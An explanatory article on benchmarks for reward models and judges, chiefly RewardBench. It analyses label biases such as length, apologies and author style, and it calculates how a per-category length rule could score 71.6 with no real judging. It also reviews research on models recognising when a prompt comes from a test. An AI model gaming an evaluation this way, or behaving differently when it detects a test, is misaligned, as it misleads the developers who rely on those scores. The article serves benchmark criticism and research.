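# Gaming benchmarks by recognising prompt categories and exploiting label biases

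## How benchmarks for judges of text are built and scored

A benchmark for judges of text tests whether a model can tell a good answer from a worse one. Each item has a prompt and two or more answers, one of which the benchmark's builders have marked as the best. A model's score is the share of items on which it picks that answer. Developers publish the scores on leaderboards and use them to compare judges, but a high score does not always reflect skill at judging quality. In some benchmarks, the marked answer is usually the longer one for one kind of prompt and the shorter one for another, so a model that recognises the kind of prompt can score well from length alone. Other surface features, such as an apology at the start of an answer, can also reveal which answer is marked as the best.

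### Reward models and prompted judges

Here, a judge is any model that scores or compares answers. Many judges are reward models, which read a prompt and one answer and return a single number that should be higher for better answers. According to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, developers usually make a reward model by copying a language model, giving the copy a final layer that outputs a number instead of the next word, and training it on pairs of answers that people have compared.

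The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

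A prompted judge is an ordinary language model given an instruction, such as to say which of two answers is more helpful. It usually reads both answers together and replies in words. Researchers also call it an "autorater" or an "LLM-as-a-judge". Some judges sit in between, such as the generative reward models that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Skill-RM*, which write a critique before giving a verdict.

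Developers often use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees one. Prompted judges do similar jobs, and Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *BiasScope* that researchers rely on them to build benchmarks and compare models. People can check only a small part of the verdicts at this scale, so a judge's errors affect whatever depends on it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers will train a language model to write them.

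Developers therefore want to know which judge is better before they build on it, but until 2024 they had little evidence to help them choose. According to Lambert and colleagues, the usual practice was to measure agreement with test sets from older preference data, where disagreement among the human annotators caps accuracy at about 60% to 70%. Several newer datasets had no test set. Even a good benchmark score is not enough to choose a reward model for RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward model should come from the same model lineage as the language model in training, because results can otherwise drop sharply even if the reward model ranks highly.

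### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

The basic unit of these benchmarks is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" (the better) and the other "rejected" (the worse). Reward models train on data in the same format. To test one, the evaluator runs it twice for each pair, once on the prompt with the chosen answer and once on the prompt with the rejected answer. The pair is a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score, and

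accuracy = number of wins / number of pairs

A model that guesses at random gets 50% on average, but with few pairs, luck can move the score noticeably. On a set of 358 pairs, random guessing will score between about 45% and 55% in 19 cases out of 20. On one set of 92 trick questions, Lambert and colleagues measured an accuracy of 17.4% for a chat model they used as a reward model. Guessing would almost never produce a score that low, so some feature of the rejected answers probably attracted high scores.

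Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, not on the margin or how the scores were produced. Scores of 2.1 and 2.0 count as much as 9 and −3, provided the chosen answer has the higher score. A program that counted the words in each answer would formally qualify as a reward model, and the evaluator could compute its accuracy in the same way.

The order in which a prompted judge reads two answers can affect its verdict, so evaluators either shuffle the order or show each pair in both orders.

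### RewardBench as the running example

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, in March 2024. Starling-RM-34B ranked first in Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and released a successor, but papers still report RewardBench scores, including *RM-OPD* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). The second paper swaps the sizes of two of the benchmark's sections. RewardBench remains a useful example because its prompts, answers and labels are all public, and because the warning about gaming by category concerned this benchmark.

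RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four main sections, which Lambert and colleagues assembled from 23 smaller sets.

| Section | Pairs | Source of the pairs | What makes the chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT Bench (68) | It comes from a stronger model or has a much higher rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT Bench (37) | It follows the instruction, while the rejected answer often only looks as if it does |
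| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), Ai2's own refusal data (200), Do-Not-Answer (136) | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984), PRM800K (447) | Its code or mathematics is correct |

AlpacaEval and MT Bench are collections of open-ended chat prompts. In the easiest AlpacaEval pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. LLMBar is a test set for prompted judges, and most of its pairs are designed to fool them. In one group, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, so it reads well but doesn't answer the question.

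In 490 of the 740 pairs in Safety, the right response is a refusal. In the other 250, the prompt contains an alarming word but is harmless, and the right response is to help. Lambert and colleagues found that some reward models erred by preferring refusals for nearly every prompt, and others by preferring compliance.

Reasoning also combines two tests, one of mathematics and one of coding. The 447 mathematics pairs each contain a reference solution and a wrong solution written by a model. There are 984 coding pairs, 164 in each of six programming languages, and they contain a working program and a version with a bug. The two programs often differ by only a word or symbol.

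People verified the answers, but in most pairs the label follows from how the builders constructed the pair. They matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's, a refusal with a harmful reply, or a human solution with a faulty machine-written one. Each of these methods can leave traces in the text that are unrelated to quality.

### From wins to a final score

The final RewardBench score is an average of averages. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety every pair counts equally, so the section score is simply the number of wins divided by the number of pairs. Reasoning is an exception. It has more than twice as many coding pairs as mathematics pairs, and Lambert and colleagues raised the weight of mathematics so that each subject makes up half of the section:

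Reasoning = ½ × (accuracy in mathematics) + ½ × (accuracy in code)

The overall score then gives the four sections equal weight:

Score = ¼ × (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning)

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading open model in the paper, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety and 97.3 on Reasoning, for an average of 90.8.

Because RewardBench's sections differ so much in size, some pairs affect the final score far more than others. One more win adds 0.070 percentage points in Chat, 0.055 in Chat Hard, 0.034 in Safety, 0.028 in mathematics and 0.013 in code. A Chat pair thus carries more than five times the weight of a coding pair, so a trick that works on the small Chat section raises the score out of proportion to the number of pairs it gets right. It makes sense here to treat mathematics and code as separate prompt categories (groups of prompts of one kind), which gives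 RewardBench five.

The original rule also included the Prior Sets, about 17,200 pairs from the test sets of four older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave them half the weight of a main section, citing noise and the lack of clearly defined tasks. The training portions of three of these datasets were public, and some models with high scores on the Prior Sets had trained on them.

Some leaderboard entries had no result for Prior Sets, the half-weight component. In *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, Haoxiang-Wang pointed out that this gave those entries an advantage, because models tended to do worse on Prior Sets than on the other sections. ArmoRM scored 74.3 on Prior Sets, which lowered its total from 90.8 to 89.0 and put it behind Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM, which had 89.0 on the four main sections and no Prior Sets result. The maintainers responded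 by switching Prior Sets off by default, and the calculations below also leave them out.

### The benchmarks in use in 2026

Newer tests have largely replaced RewardBench. RewardBench 2, also from Ai2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of the prompts have one right answer among four, so random guessing scores 25% on these. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts and, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), tests whether a judge still notices small differences in content when length and formatting vary. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is objectively correct.

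Chen and colleagues compared judges on all three benchmarks in June 2026. Their best results under the standard rules were 85.0% on RewardBench 2, 92.8% on RM-Bench and 85.2% on JudgeBench. The RewardBench 2 figure is less than a point above the top score of 84.1% in the paper by Malik and colleagues, but scores on JudgeBench have risen much more. *JudgeBench* originally reported that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, and in the June comparison GPT-4o still scored 59.8%, some 25 points behind the leader. The only closed models tested as judges in June were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the strongest judges of late 2026 could well do better than these figures.

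Models still seem to have room to improve on the newer benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that scores are not yet clustered near the maximum. The lab's *JudgeBench* page covers 19 models, and ScalerLab, the group behind JudgeBench, keeps a public leaderboard. High scores on these tests may also be fragile. Lai and colleagues made a harder version of JudgeBench by rewriting the rejected answers to appeal to known biases of judges, and four of the five strong models they tested did no better than chance.

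### The warning about gaming by category

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) suggest in an appendix to *Foundational Autoraters* that a submission could game RewardBench by category. The team, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, had trained a family of judges named FLAMe on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks. Their best entry on RewardBench scored 87.8%, which placed sixth in mid-July 2024. The top model at the time, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored 92.2%.

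While evaluating their models, Vu and colleagues counted how often the chosen answer was the longer of the two. The longer answer was usually right in Chat but usually wrong in Chat Hard, mathematics and code. They wrote that an adversarial submission "might strategically select longer or shorter outputs based on prompt categories" and so reach a higher score without being a strong judge.

The scoring rule does not prevent this. Coding prompts are easy to recognise, and the length of an answer is easy to measure. A submission could return the word count as its score when the prompt looks like casual chat, and the negative word count when the prompt contains a program. Each correct ordering would earn the same credit as one produced by reading the answers.

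Vu and colleagues advised researchers to test judges on a wide variety of benchmarks instead of relying on RewardBench alone. They warned about what a submission could do, but did not identify any leaderboard entry that had done it or estimate how much a submission would gain.

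## Where label biases come from and how large they are

When a benchmark's builders pair answers from two sources, the answers differ in length, opening and word choice as well as quality. A surface feature that predicts which answer has the "chosen" label is a label cue, and the measured strength of this link within a prompt category is a label bias. RewardBench pairs different sources in different categories, so a cue that marks the better answer in one category can mark the worse one in another.

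### How each pairing affects length

The table shows the length bias that Vu and colleagues measured in each category. Without a length bias, every figure would be close to 50%.

| Category | Chosen answer is longer | Source of the chosen answer | Source of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | Mostly a strong chat model | Mostly a much weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | Often a weaker model that follows the instruction | Often a stronger model that answers a different instruction |
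| Mathematics | 6.5% | A human reference solution | A wrong solution by a version of GPT-4 |
| Code | 35.7% | A working program | The same program with a bug |
| Safety | 41.9% | A refusal (490 pairs) or a helpful reply (250) | A harmful reply (490 pairs) or a refusal (250) |

In Chat, 290 of the 358 pairs come from three match-ups between models. The most lopsided is GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat a reference model's 97.7% of the time, while Alpaca's do so only 26.5% of the time. The stronger model in such a match-up tends to write more, which would explain why the longer answer is usually right. Lambert and colleagues anticipated this and chose one match-up, Llama 2 Chat 70B against Guanaco 13B, because the two models' answers have nearly the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). That match-up supplies only 95 pairs. If the longer answer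 is right in half of them, it must be right in about 90% of the other 263.

Chat Hard reverses the relationship between model strength and label. In the largest group of its LLMBar pairs, the rejected answer comes from a stronger model than the chosen one and tends to look more appealing, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In two smaller groups, GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer, either by responding to a variation of the instruction or by being deliberately unhelpful. The rejected answers misled judges built on ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and Falcon, which all did worse than chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

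The largest bias is in mathematics, where the chosen answer is longer in only about 29 of 447 pairs. People usually write terse reference solutions, while language models tend to spell out each step. Lambert and colleagues measured accuracies of 4.3%, 8.7% and 10.7% for three reward models on these pairs. A judge that always picked the longer answer would do about as badly, though low accuracy alone doesn't prove that length caused the errors.

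Code is different because both programs in a pair come from the same source. The 35.7% figure probably overstates the bias, because two programs that differ by a single symbol can be equally long, and such a tie lowers the percentage without making the correct program shorter. Vu and colleagues do not report the number of ties.

Safety looks nearly balanced because it combines two opposite length biases. A refusal is usually shorter than a full reply, so the chosen answer tends to be shorter when the request should be refused and longer when it should be answered. If refusals were always shorter, the chosen answer would be longer only in the 250 pairs where it is the helpful reply, or 33.8% of the section. The actual figure is 41.9%, perhaps because some refusals are long. For 200 of the pairs, Lambert and colleagues took the refusals from GPT-3.5, whose refusals they found more varied and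 detailed than GPT-4's. Length therefore probably predicts the chosen answer much better within each kind of request than the overall figure suggests.

Across all 2,985 pairs in the benchmark, the longer answer is right about 37% of the time. That figure alone suggests a moderate bias towards short answers, but it also hides the opposite bias in Chat and the extreme one in mathematics.

### Words that reveal the label

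Vu and colleagues also found cues in individual words. In Safety, the word "sorry" appeared nearly 23% more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. In mathematics, the words "i", "can", "need", "to" and "find" appeared mostly in rejected answers. These words fit a model narrating its work ("I need to find..."), which is rare in textbook-style solutions.

Safety also contains 250 pairs with harmless prompts, which weaken the link between "sorry" and the chosen answer. The rejected answer here is always a full or partial refusal. When none of their models refused such a prompt, Lambert and colleagues inserted a stock sentence that begins with "Sorry", so in these pairs the word often appears in the rejected answer.

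The instructions for the people who checked the pairs ruled out refusals as chosen answers in every category that tests a capability, which is every category except Safety, and told them to expect refusals in the safety pairs. This is a sensible standard for a helpful assistant, but it also means that what an apology indicates about which answer is labelled correct depends on the kind of prompt.

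### Recognising which model wrote an answer

A judge could also exploit the identity of the author. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well a classifier can tell which language model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained the classifier on 10,000 from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

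Controlling length and formatting does little to hide which model wrote an answer. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy in identifying the model was 96.3%. It fell to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. The first token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) alone gave about 50% accuracy.

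Much of the signal comes from word choice, since shuffling the words in an answer barely reduced accuracy. Some also comes from the content, since accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers. Classifiers trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another were still right at least 88% of the time.

In all 290 of RewardBench's AlpacaEval pairs, the label depends only on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 Turbo always beats Alpaca 7B, and Llama 2 Chat 70B always beats Guanaco 13B, including in the 95 pairs where the builders tried to neutralise length. A submission that could always tell which model wrote each answer would get every pair right without comparing quality. Sun and colleagues did not run their classifier on RewardBench, so its accuracy there is unknown. However, GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B are probably easier to tell apart than five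 leading chat models.

Knowing which model wrote an answer is less useful for predicting its label when the same models wrote both chosen and rejected answers. Only one of the eight models that wrote rejected answers in the easy MT Bench pairs also wrote chosen ones, compared with 15 of 20 in the hard pairs. Models from the same family are also harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly distinguished among four sizes of Qwen2.5 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

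### An automated search for cues in RewardBench 2

Vu and colleagues found their cues by checking length and individual words. A broader search has to propose many possible cues and discard those that fit the labels by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated such a search and ran it on each domain of RewardBench 2.

Their program works in three steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than 300 words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. The program also removes near-duplicates.
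2. **Test.** The program runs every pattern on 70% of the data and uses a statistical test to see whether the pattern goes with one label more often than chance would explain. It corrects for the number of patterns tested, since some of several hundred would otherwise pass by luck.
3. **Replicate.** It repeats the test on the other 30% and keeps only the patterns that pass again.

A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both tests. The odds ratio compares the odds of a label when the cue is present with the odds when it is absent. Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers, of which 25 are chosen and 75 rejected, and 20 of them contain an apology:

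| | Chosen | Rejected | Odds of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 15 | 5 | 15 / 5 = 3 |
| No apology | 10 | 70 | 10 / 70 = 1/7 |

The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1/7, which is 21. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that apologies were unrelated to the label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also report precision, the share of answers with the cue that have the predicted label. In the example, it is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision has to be compared with the base rate, which is how common the label is overall. Most RewardBench 2 items have one right answer among four, so the base rate is about 75% for "rejected" and 25% for "chosen". A precision of 82% for "rejected" is only 7 points above the base rate, while 89% for "chosen" is 64 points above it.

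The table gives examples from each domain, with the number of cues that passed both tests.

| Domain | Cues found | Example | Predicts | Odds ratio | Precision | Approximate base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 75% |
| | | The phrase "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% | 75% |
| Safety | 61 | Request about personal information, and a refusal phrase in the answer | Chosen | 161 | 100% | 25% |
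| | | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 25% |
| Math | 4 | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 25% |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 25% |
| Ties | 195 | Answer begins with "The", "A" or "An" | Rejected | 2.61 | 88% | 75% |
| | | Answer much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 75% |
| Precise IF | 0 | None of 95 candidates passed | – | – | – | – |

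Answer length in the Focus domain shows why both numbers matter. Most answers there have more than 300 words, so knowing that an answer is that long barely helps predict whether it is chosen. But the odds ratio of 6.39 implies that an answer of 300 words or fewer is chosen about 58% of the time, more than double the base rate. Only about one answer in six is that short, so the cue applies to few answers.

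The cue in Math is an entire stock phrase offering to help the user solve the problem step by step. The words "step by step" alone have a precision of only 50%. The full phrase may be how one model that is good at mathematics usually opens its responses, in which case the cue works by identifying that model. None of the four cues found in Math concerns length, which was by far the strongest known cue in the mathematics pairs of the first RewardBench.

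Ties contains questions with several correct answers. One of its cues is the name of a Harry Potter house, which predicts "chosen" with 53% precision. The cue presumably comes from one or two questions about the books. It would be useless as a general rule for judging text but would earn points on this benchmark.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the result for Precise IF, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions, may mean that the domain has no surface cues or that it has cues their short lines of code cannot express. Their code could miss cues in any domain for the second reason. For instance, it cannot detect a writing style, so it would miss much of what Sun and colleagues' classifier detects.

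#### The strongest cue combines the prompt with the answer

The cue with an odds ratio of 161 combines a prompt about personal information with an answer that contains a refusal phrase. The paper's main text attributes the figure to apologetic refusals in general, but its tables give this combination. A precision of 100% means that every such answer in the held-out data was a chosen one. With no exceptions, the odds ratio would normally be infinite, so the figure of 161 probably comes from a correction for small samples and matters less than the absence of exceptions.

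This cue is a small version of the category-by-category strategy that Vu and colleagues warned about. Across Safety, apologetic or refusal phrases predict the chosen answer with 67% precision. But adding a condition about the prompt doesn't always raise precision. Apologetic language has 89% precision across Safety, while an apologetic word in response to a request about personal information has 83%.

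#### A cue in the data is not proof that judges use it

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any judge relies on the cues they found in RewardBench 2, but they did test for reliance in another experiment. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found ten cues in the training data. They then had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the right answer, and measured whether the models' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no reliable effect on either model, although that test used only 27 examples and could have missed a small effect.

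A high odds ratio is thus weak evidence that existing judges take a shortcut, but much stronger evidence that someone could build a submission that takes one, since a programmer can write the rule directly.

### When a cue is part of the right answer

Some cues seem legitimate. A judge should prefer a refusal when a user asks for help with something dangerous, so refusals can predict the chosen answer on those prompts without the benchmark being flawed. Calling every such link a bias would make it impossible to test safety.

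Definitional cues are part of what makes an answer better, while accidental cues only accompany better answers. One way to tell them apart is to edit an answer so that only the cue changes, then ask whether a careful person applying the benchmark's own standard would still give it the same label. Deleting "I'm sorry" from a refusal leaves it a refusal and still the better answer, so the apology is accidental. Replacing the refusal with working instructions for the dangerous task changes the label, so the refusal is definitional. In mathematics, adding explanation to a correct solution does not make it wrong, and shortening a wrong one does not make it right, so length is accidental there even though it is an excellent predictor of the label.

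Statistics alone cannot distinguish definitional cues from accidental ones. Ravuru and Srivastava's program can discard a cue as definitional if it appears in more than 90% of the answers with a given label, but a definitional cue can be rarer than that. In two collections of film reviews, words such as "superb" and "terrible" had average odds ratios of about 5, similar to many accidental cues, even though they express the opinion that the label records. When GPT-4o removed such words but preserved the opinion, BERT's predictions moved by less than one percentage point on average, evidently because BERT could detect the opinion from the rest of the text. This test depends on good editing, and a person who checked 100 of the edits from the other experiments found that 94 had kept the right label.

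A judge can still use a definitional cue as a shortcut. Safety is meant to measure whether a judge can tell which requests deserve a refusal, and a judge that prefers every refusal lacks that ability. In Lambert and colleagues' results, a model called beaver-7b-v1.0-cost shows this habit. It ranked the refusal higher in 99.4% of one set of pairs where refusing was right, but preferred the helpful reply in only 35.2% of the pairs where the prompt was harmless. Harmless prompts reveal the habit only if a judge cannot identify them by some superficial feature.

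It is harder to tell whether a preference for length is a bias when the task calls for detail. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long answers in which the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones in all five categories. Most of the chosen answers come from large proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, much as in RewardBench's Chat section. The researchers argue that the length difference need not be a bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

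Their own figures leave room for doubt. In the reasoning category, where they labelled answers by whether the solution was correct, the chosen answers are on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones. In the other four categories, where GPT-4o scored the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choice, the chosen answers are between 33% and 55% longer. Detail may matter more in an essay than in a proof, or the two models may have favoured length when they assigned the labels. Having an editor cut the chosen answers to the length of the rejected ones could help to separate these explanations. If people still preferred the chosen answers, length alone could not account for the labels.

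## How a category rule turns biases into a score

A submission can turn label biases into points with a category rule, which identifies the kind of prompt and then picks an answer by the cue that works for that kind. The rule has four steps:

1. Read the prompt.
2. Identify its category, such as chat, mathematics or code.
3. Look up which way the label bias points in that category. For length on RewardBench, this takes a table with five entries: "longer" for Chat and "shorter" for the other four categories.
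4. Measure the cue in each answer and pick the answer it favours.

The table in step 3 is easy to fill in. RewardBench's labels are public, so anyone can count how often the longer answer is right. Hiding the labels would do little to prevent this if the leaderboard published a score for each section. Someone could submit a program that always picks the longer answer, then enter "longer" for each section that scored above 50% and "shorter" for each that scored below.

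### Recognising the category from the prompt

Step 2 is usually easy too, because builders draw different categories from different sources, whose prompts look different. RewardBench's coding prompts include the first lines of a function for the answer to complete. Its mathematics questions come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Many of its harmless safety prompts contain a trigger word, such as "assassination" in a question about how to describe one in a novel. Other benchmarks attach the same instruction about answer format to every multiple-choice question. A short program could detect most of these cues.

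Researchers have measured a closely related skill, telling test prompts apart from real users' messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), Devbunova trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that here sorts prompts using a language model's internal activations, on 1,076 questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and an equal number of opening messages from real chats, matched for length. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as tests. Devbunova held back no test data for this comparison, reasoning that format makes it trivial.

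The probe relied on layout. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark-style questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. This is a serious flaw for research on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested), because the probe did not detect the purpose of a prompt. A category rule, however, depends only on where the prompt came from, which layout often reveals.

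Layout doesn't identify every category of prompt. The same probe labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, presumably because harmful requests look like ordinary messages. A detector for safety prompts would have to use their subject matter.

Models do less well when researchers simply ask them whether a transcript comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUROC of 0.83, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and measured AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest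 model did best in each of the three closed families, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, so the stronger models of late 2026 may well score higher. These transcripts include the model's replies, however, so the figures do not show how well models can recognise a test from the prompt alone.

Smaller open models are weaker at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate layout from purpose, the best score was 0.622, and two models that had relied on layout fell to about 0.5.

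Using prompts alone, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a probe from just 16 pairs of short phrases, such as one about talking to a real user and one about talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open models, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet on one benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that the model had noticed the difference. A judge might likewise treat categories differently without showing it in its written explanations.

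Devbunova's result is probably the best guide to what a submission could do, since the submission's builder can train a classifier on labelled examples and need not rely on prompting a model. None of these experiments sorted prompts into RewardBench's own categories, and one of the distinctions between those categories is much harder to make than the rest.

### The score of a category rule

Suppose each category has a weight w in the final score, with the weights adding up to 1, and let p be the share of its pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one. A global rule uses the same direction everywhere. Always picking the longer answer scores Σwp, the weighted average of the p values, and always picking the shorter one scores the rest, so

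best global rule = max(Σwp, 1 − Σwp)

A category rule can choose the better direction in each category separately:

category rule = Σ w × max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose a benchmark has two categories of equal weight, and the longer answer is right 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. A global rule that always picks the longer answer scores 50%, the same as guessing. A category rule that picks the longer answer in the first category and the shorter answer in the second scores 80%. A builder who checked only the overall balance of lengths would miss this bias. If the two figures were 80% and 60%, both rules would pick the longer answer every time and score 70%, so recognising the category would not raise the score.

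The gain can be written in a way that explains both cases. Let A be the sum of w × (p − ½) over the categories that favour longer answers, and B the sum of w × (½ − p) over those that favour shorter ones. The category rule scores ½ + A + B. The best global rule scores ½ plus the difference between A and B, because the two kinds of bias work against each other. Subtracting one from the other gives

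gain from recognising the category = 2 × min(A, B)

The gain is therefore zero whenever all the biases point the same way, however strong they are.

The same reasoning applies to benchmarks with more than two answers per prompt, or with cues other than length. In each category, the submission uses the simple rule with the highest accuracy, and that accuracy replaces max(p, 1 − p) in the formula. Ravuru and Srivastava found different cues in different domains of RewardBench 2, so a category rule there would change which cue it uses, as well as the direction, from one domain to another.

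### What the rule would score on RewardBench

The length biases that Vu and colleagues measured are enough to calculate what a category rule would score. Chat, Chat Hard and Safety each count for a quarter of the score, and mathematics and code for an eighth each:

always longer = ¼ × (79.1 + 29.6 + 41.9) + ⅛ × (6.5 + 35.7) = 42.9

always shorter = 100 − 42.9 = 57.1

category rule = ¼ × (79.1 + 70.4 + 58.1) + ⅛ × (93.5 + 64.3) = 71.6

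Recognising the category adds about 14.5 points to the score of the best global rule, which is to always pick the shorter answer. The whole gain comes from Chat, the only category where the longer answer is usually right. In the other four categories, the two rules make identical choices.

This is a calculation, not the result of running a submission. It ignores ties in length, which matter most in code. Even if length predicted nothing in code, so the rule got only half of the coding pairs right, the total would still be 69.8.

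The table compares the rule with three models from 2024, using the scores that Vu and colleagues list for the same four-section average.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule (length only) | 79.1 | 70.4 | 58.1 | 78.9 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.2 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

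A program that measures only length would have beaten GPT-3.5-turbo by 7 points and come within 5 points of Llama-3-70B, though it would not have come near the top of the leaderboard. Its section scores are more worrying than its average. It ties with GPT-4o on Chat Hard, which is supposed to be difficult, and slightly beats Llama-3-70B on Reasoning. Compared with real judges, it does worst on Chat, which even weak judges find easy.

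A submission would therefore gain more by combining the rule with a real judge. If GPT-3.5-turbo judged Chat and Safety, and the length rule decided Chat Hard and Reasoning, the average would rise from 64.5 to about 76, level with Llama-3-70B. Using the rule for Reasoning alone would add about 5 points and would require recognising only mathematics and code, the two easiest categories to spot.

#### Telling Chat from Chat Hard

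Telling Chat from Chat Hard is the hardest distinction and the most valuable, because both sections contain general instructions but their length biases point in opposite directions. Lambert and colleagues describe one group of 100 Chat Hard pairs as similar to the pairs in Chat. A submission that could not separate the two sections at all would have to treat them as one category, in which the longer answer is right 54% of the time. It would score 61.4, and its gain over "always shorter" would shrink from 14.5 points to just over 4.

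RewardBench's prompts are public, so a submission could get around this by storing a list of which prompts belong to which section. Some prompts might still be ambiguous, because both sections include pairs from MT Bench, though Chat Hard has few of them. But a builder willing to store the prompts could just as easily store the right answers, and would then not need a length rule.

### When the detector makes mistakes

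A detector that misidentifies some prompts will lose part of the gain. Let a be the share of a category's prompts for which the detector leads to the right direction. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether the cue works on a particular item, then

score = ½ + Σ w × (2a − 1) × |p − ½|

The formula gives the full score of the category rule when the detector is perfect (a = 1) and 50% when it is a coin flip (a = ½). Only mistakes about the direction of the bias affect the score. Confusing mathematics with code doesn't lower it on RewardBench, for example, because the shorter answer is usually right in both.

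For RewardBench, the detector has just one job, which is to separate Chat from everything else. Let h be the share of Chat prompts it recognises and f the share of other prompts it mistakes for Chat, assuming that f is the same in every other category. The score in points is then

score = 57.1 + 14.5h − 28.7f

A detector that recognised 90% of Chat prompts and mistook 5% of other prompts for Chat would score 68.7. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the score about twice as much as raising the detection rate by one point increases it, partly because the other categories make up three quarters of the score. A detector therefore raises the score only if it flags Chat prompts at more than about twice the rate of other prompts.

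The formula also gives an estimate of how accurately a detector must spot Chat prompts, assuming that its scores for Chat prompts and for other prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The best open model in the study by Nayan and colleagues spotted tests with an AUROC of 0.714. A detector that spotted Chat prompts that well would add only about 2 points, even with the best possible threshold. An AUROC of 0.89, the highest that Li and colleagues measured, would add about 7. To gain nearly all of the 14.5 points, a submission would need a detector nearly as accurate as Devbunova's probe.

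### From finer categories to the answer key

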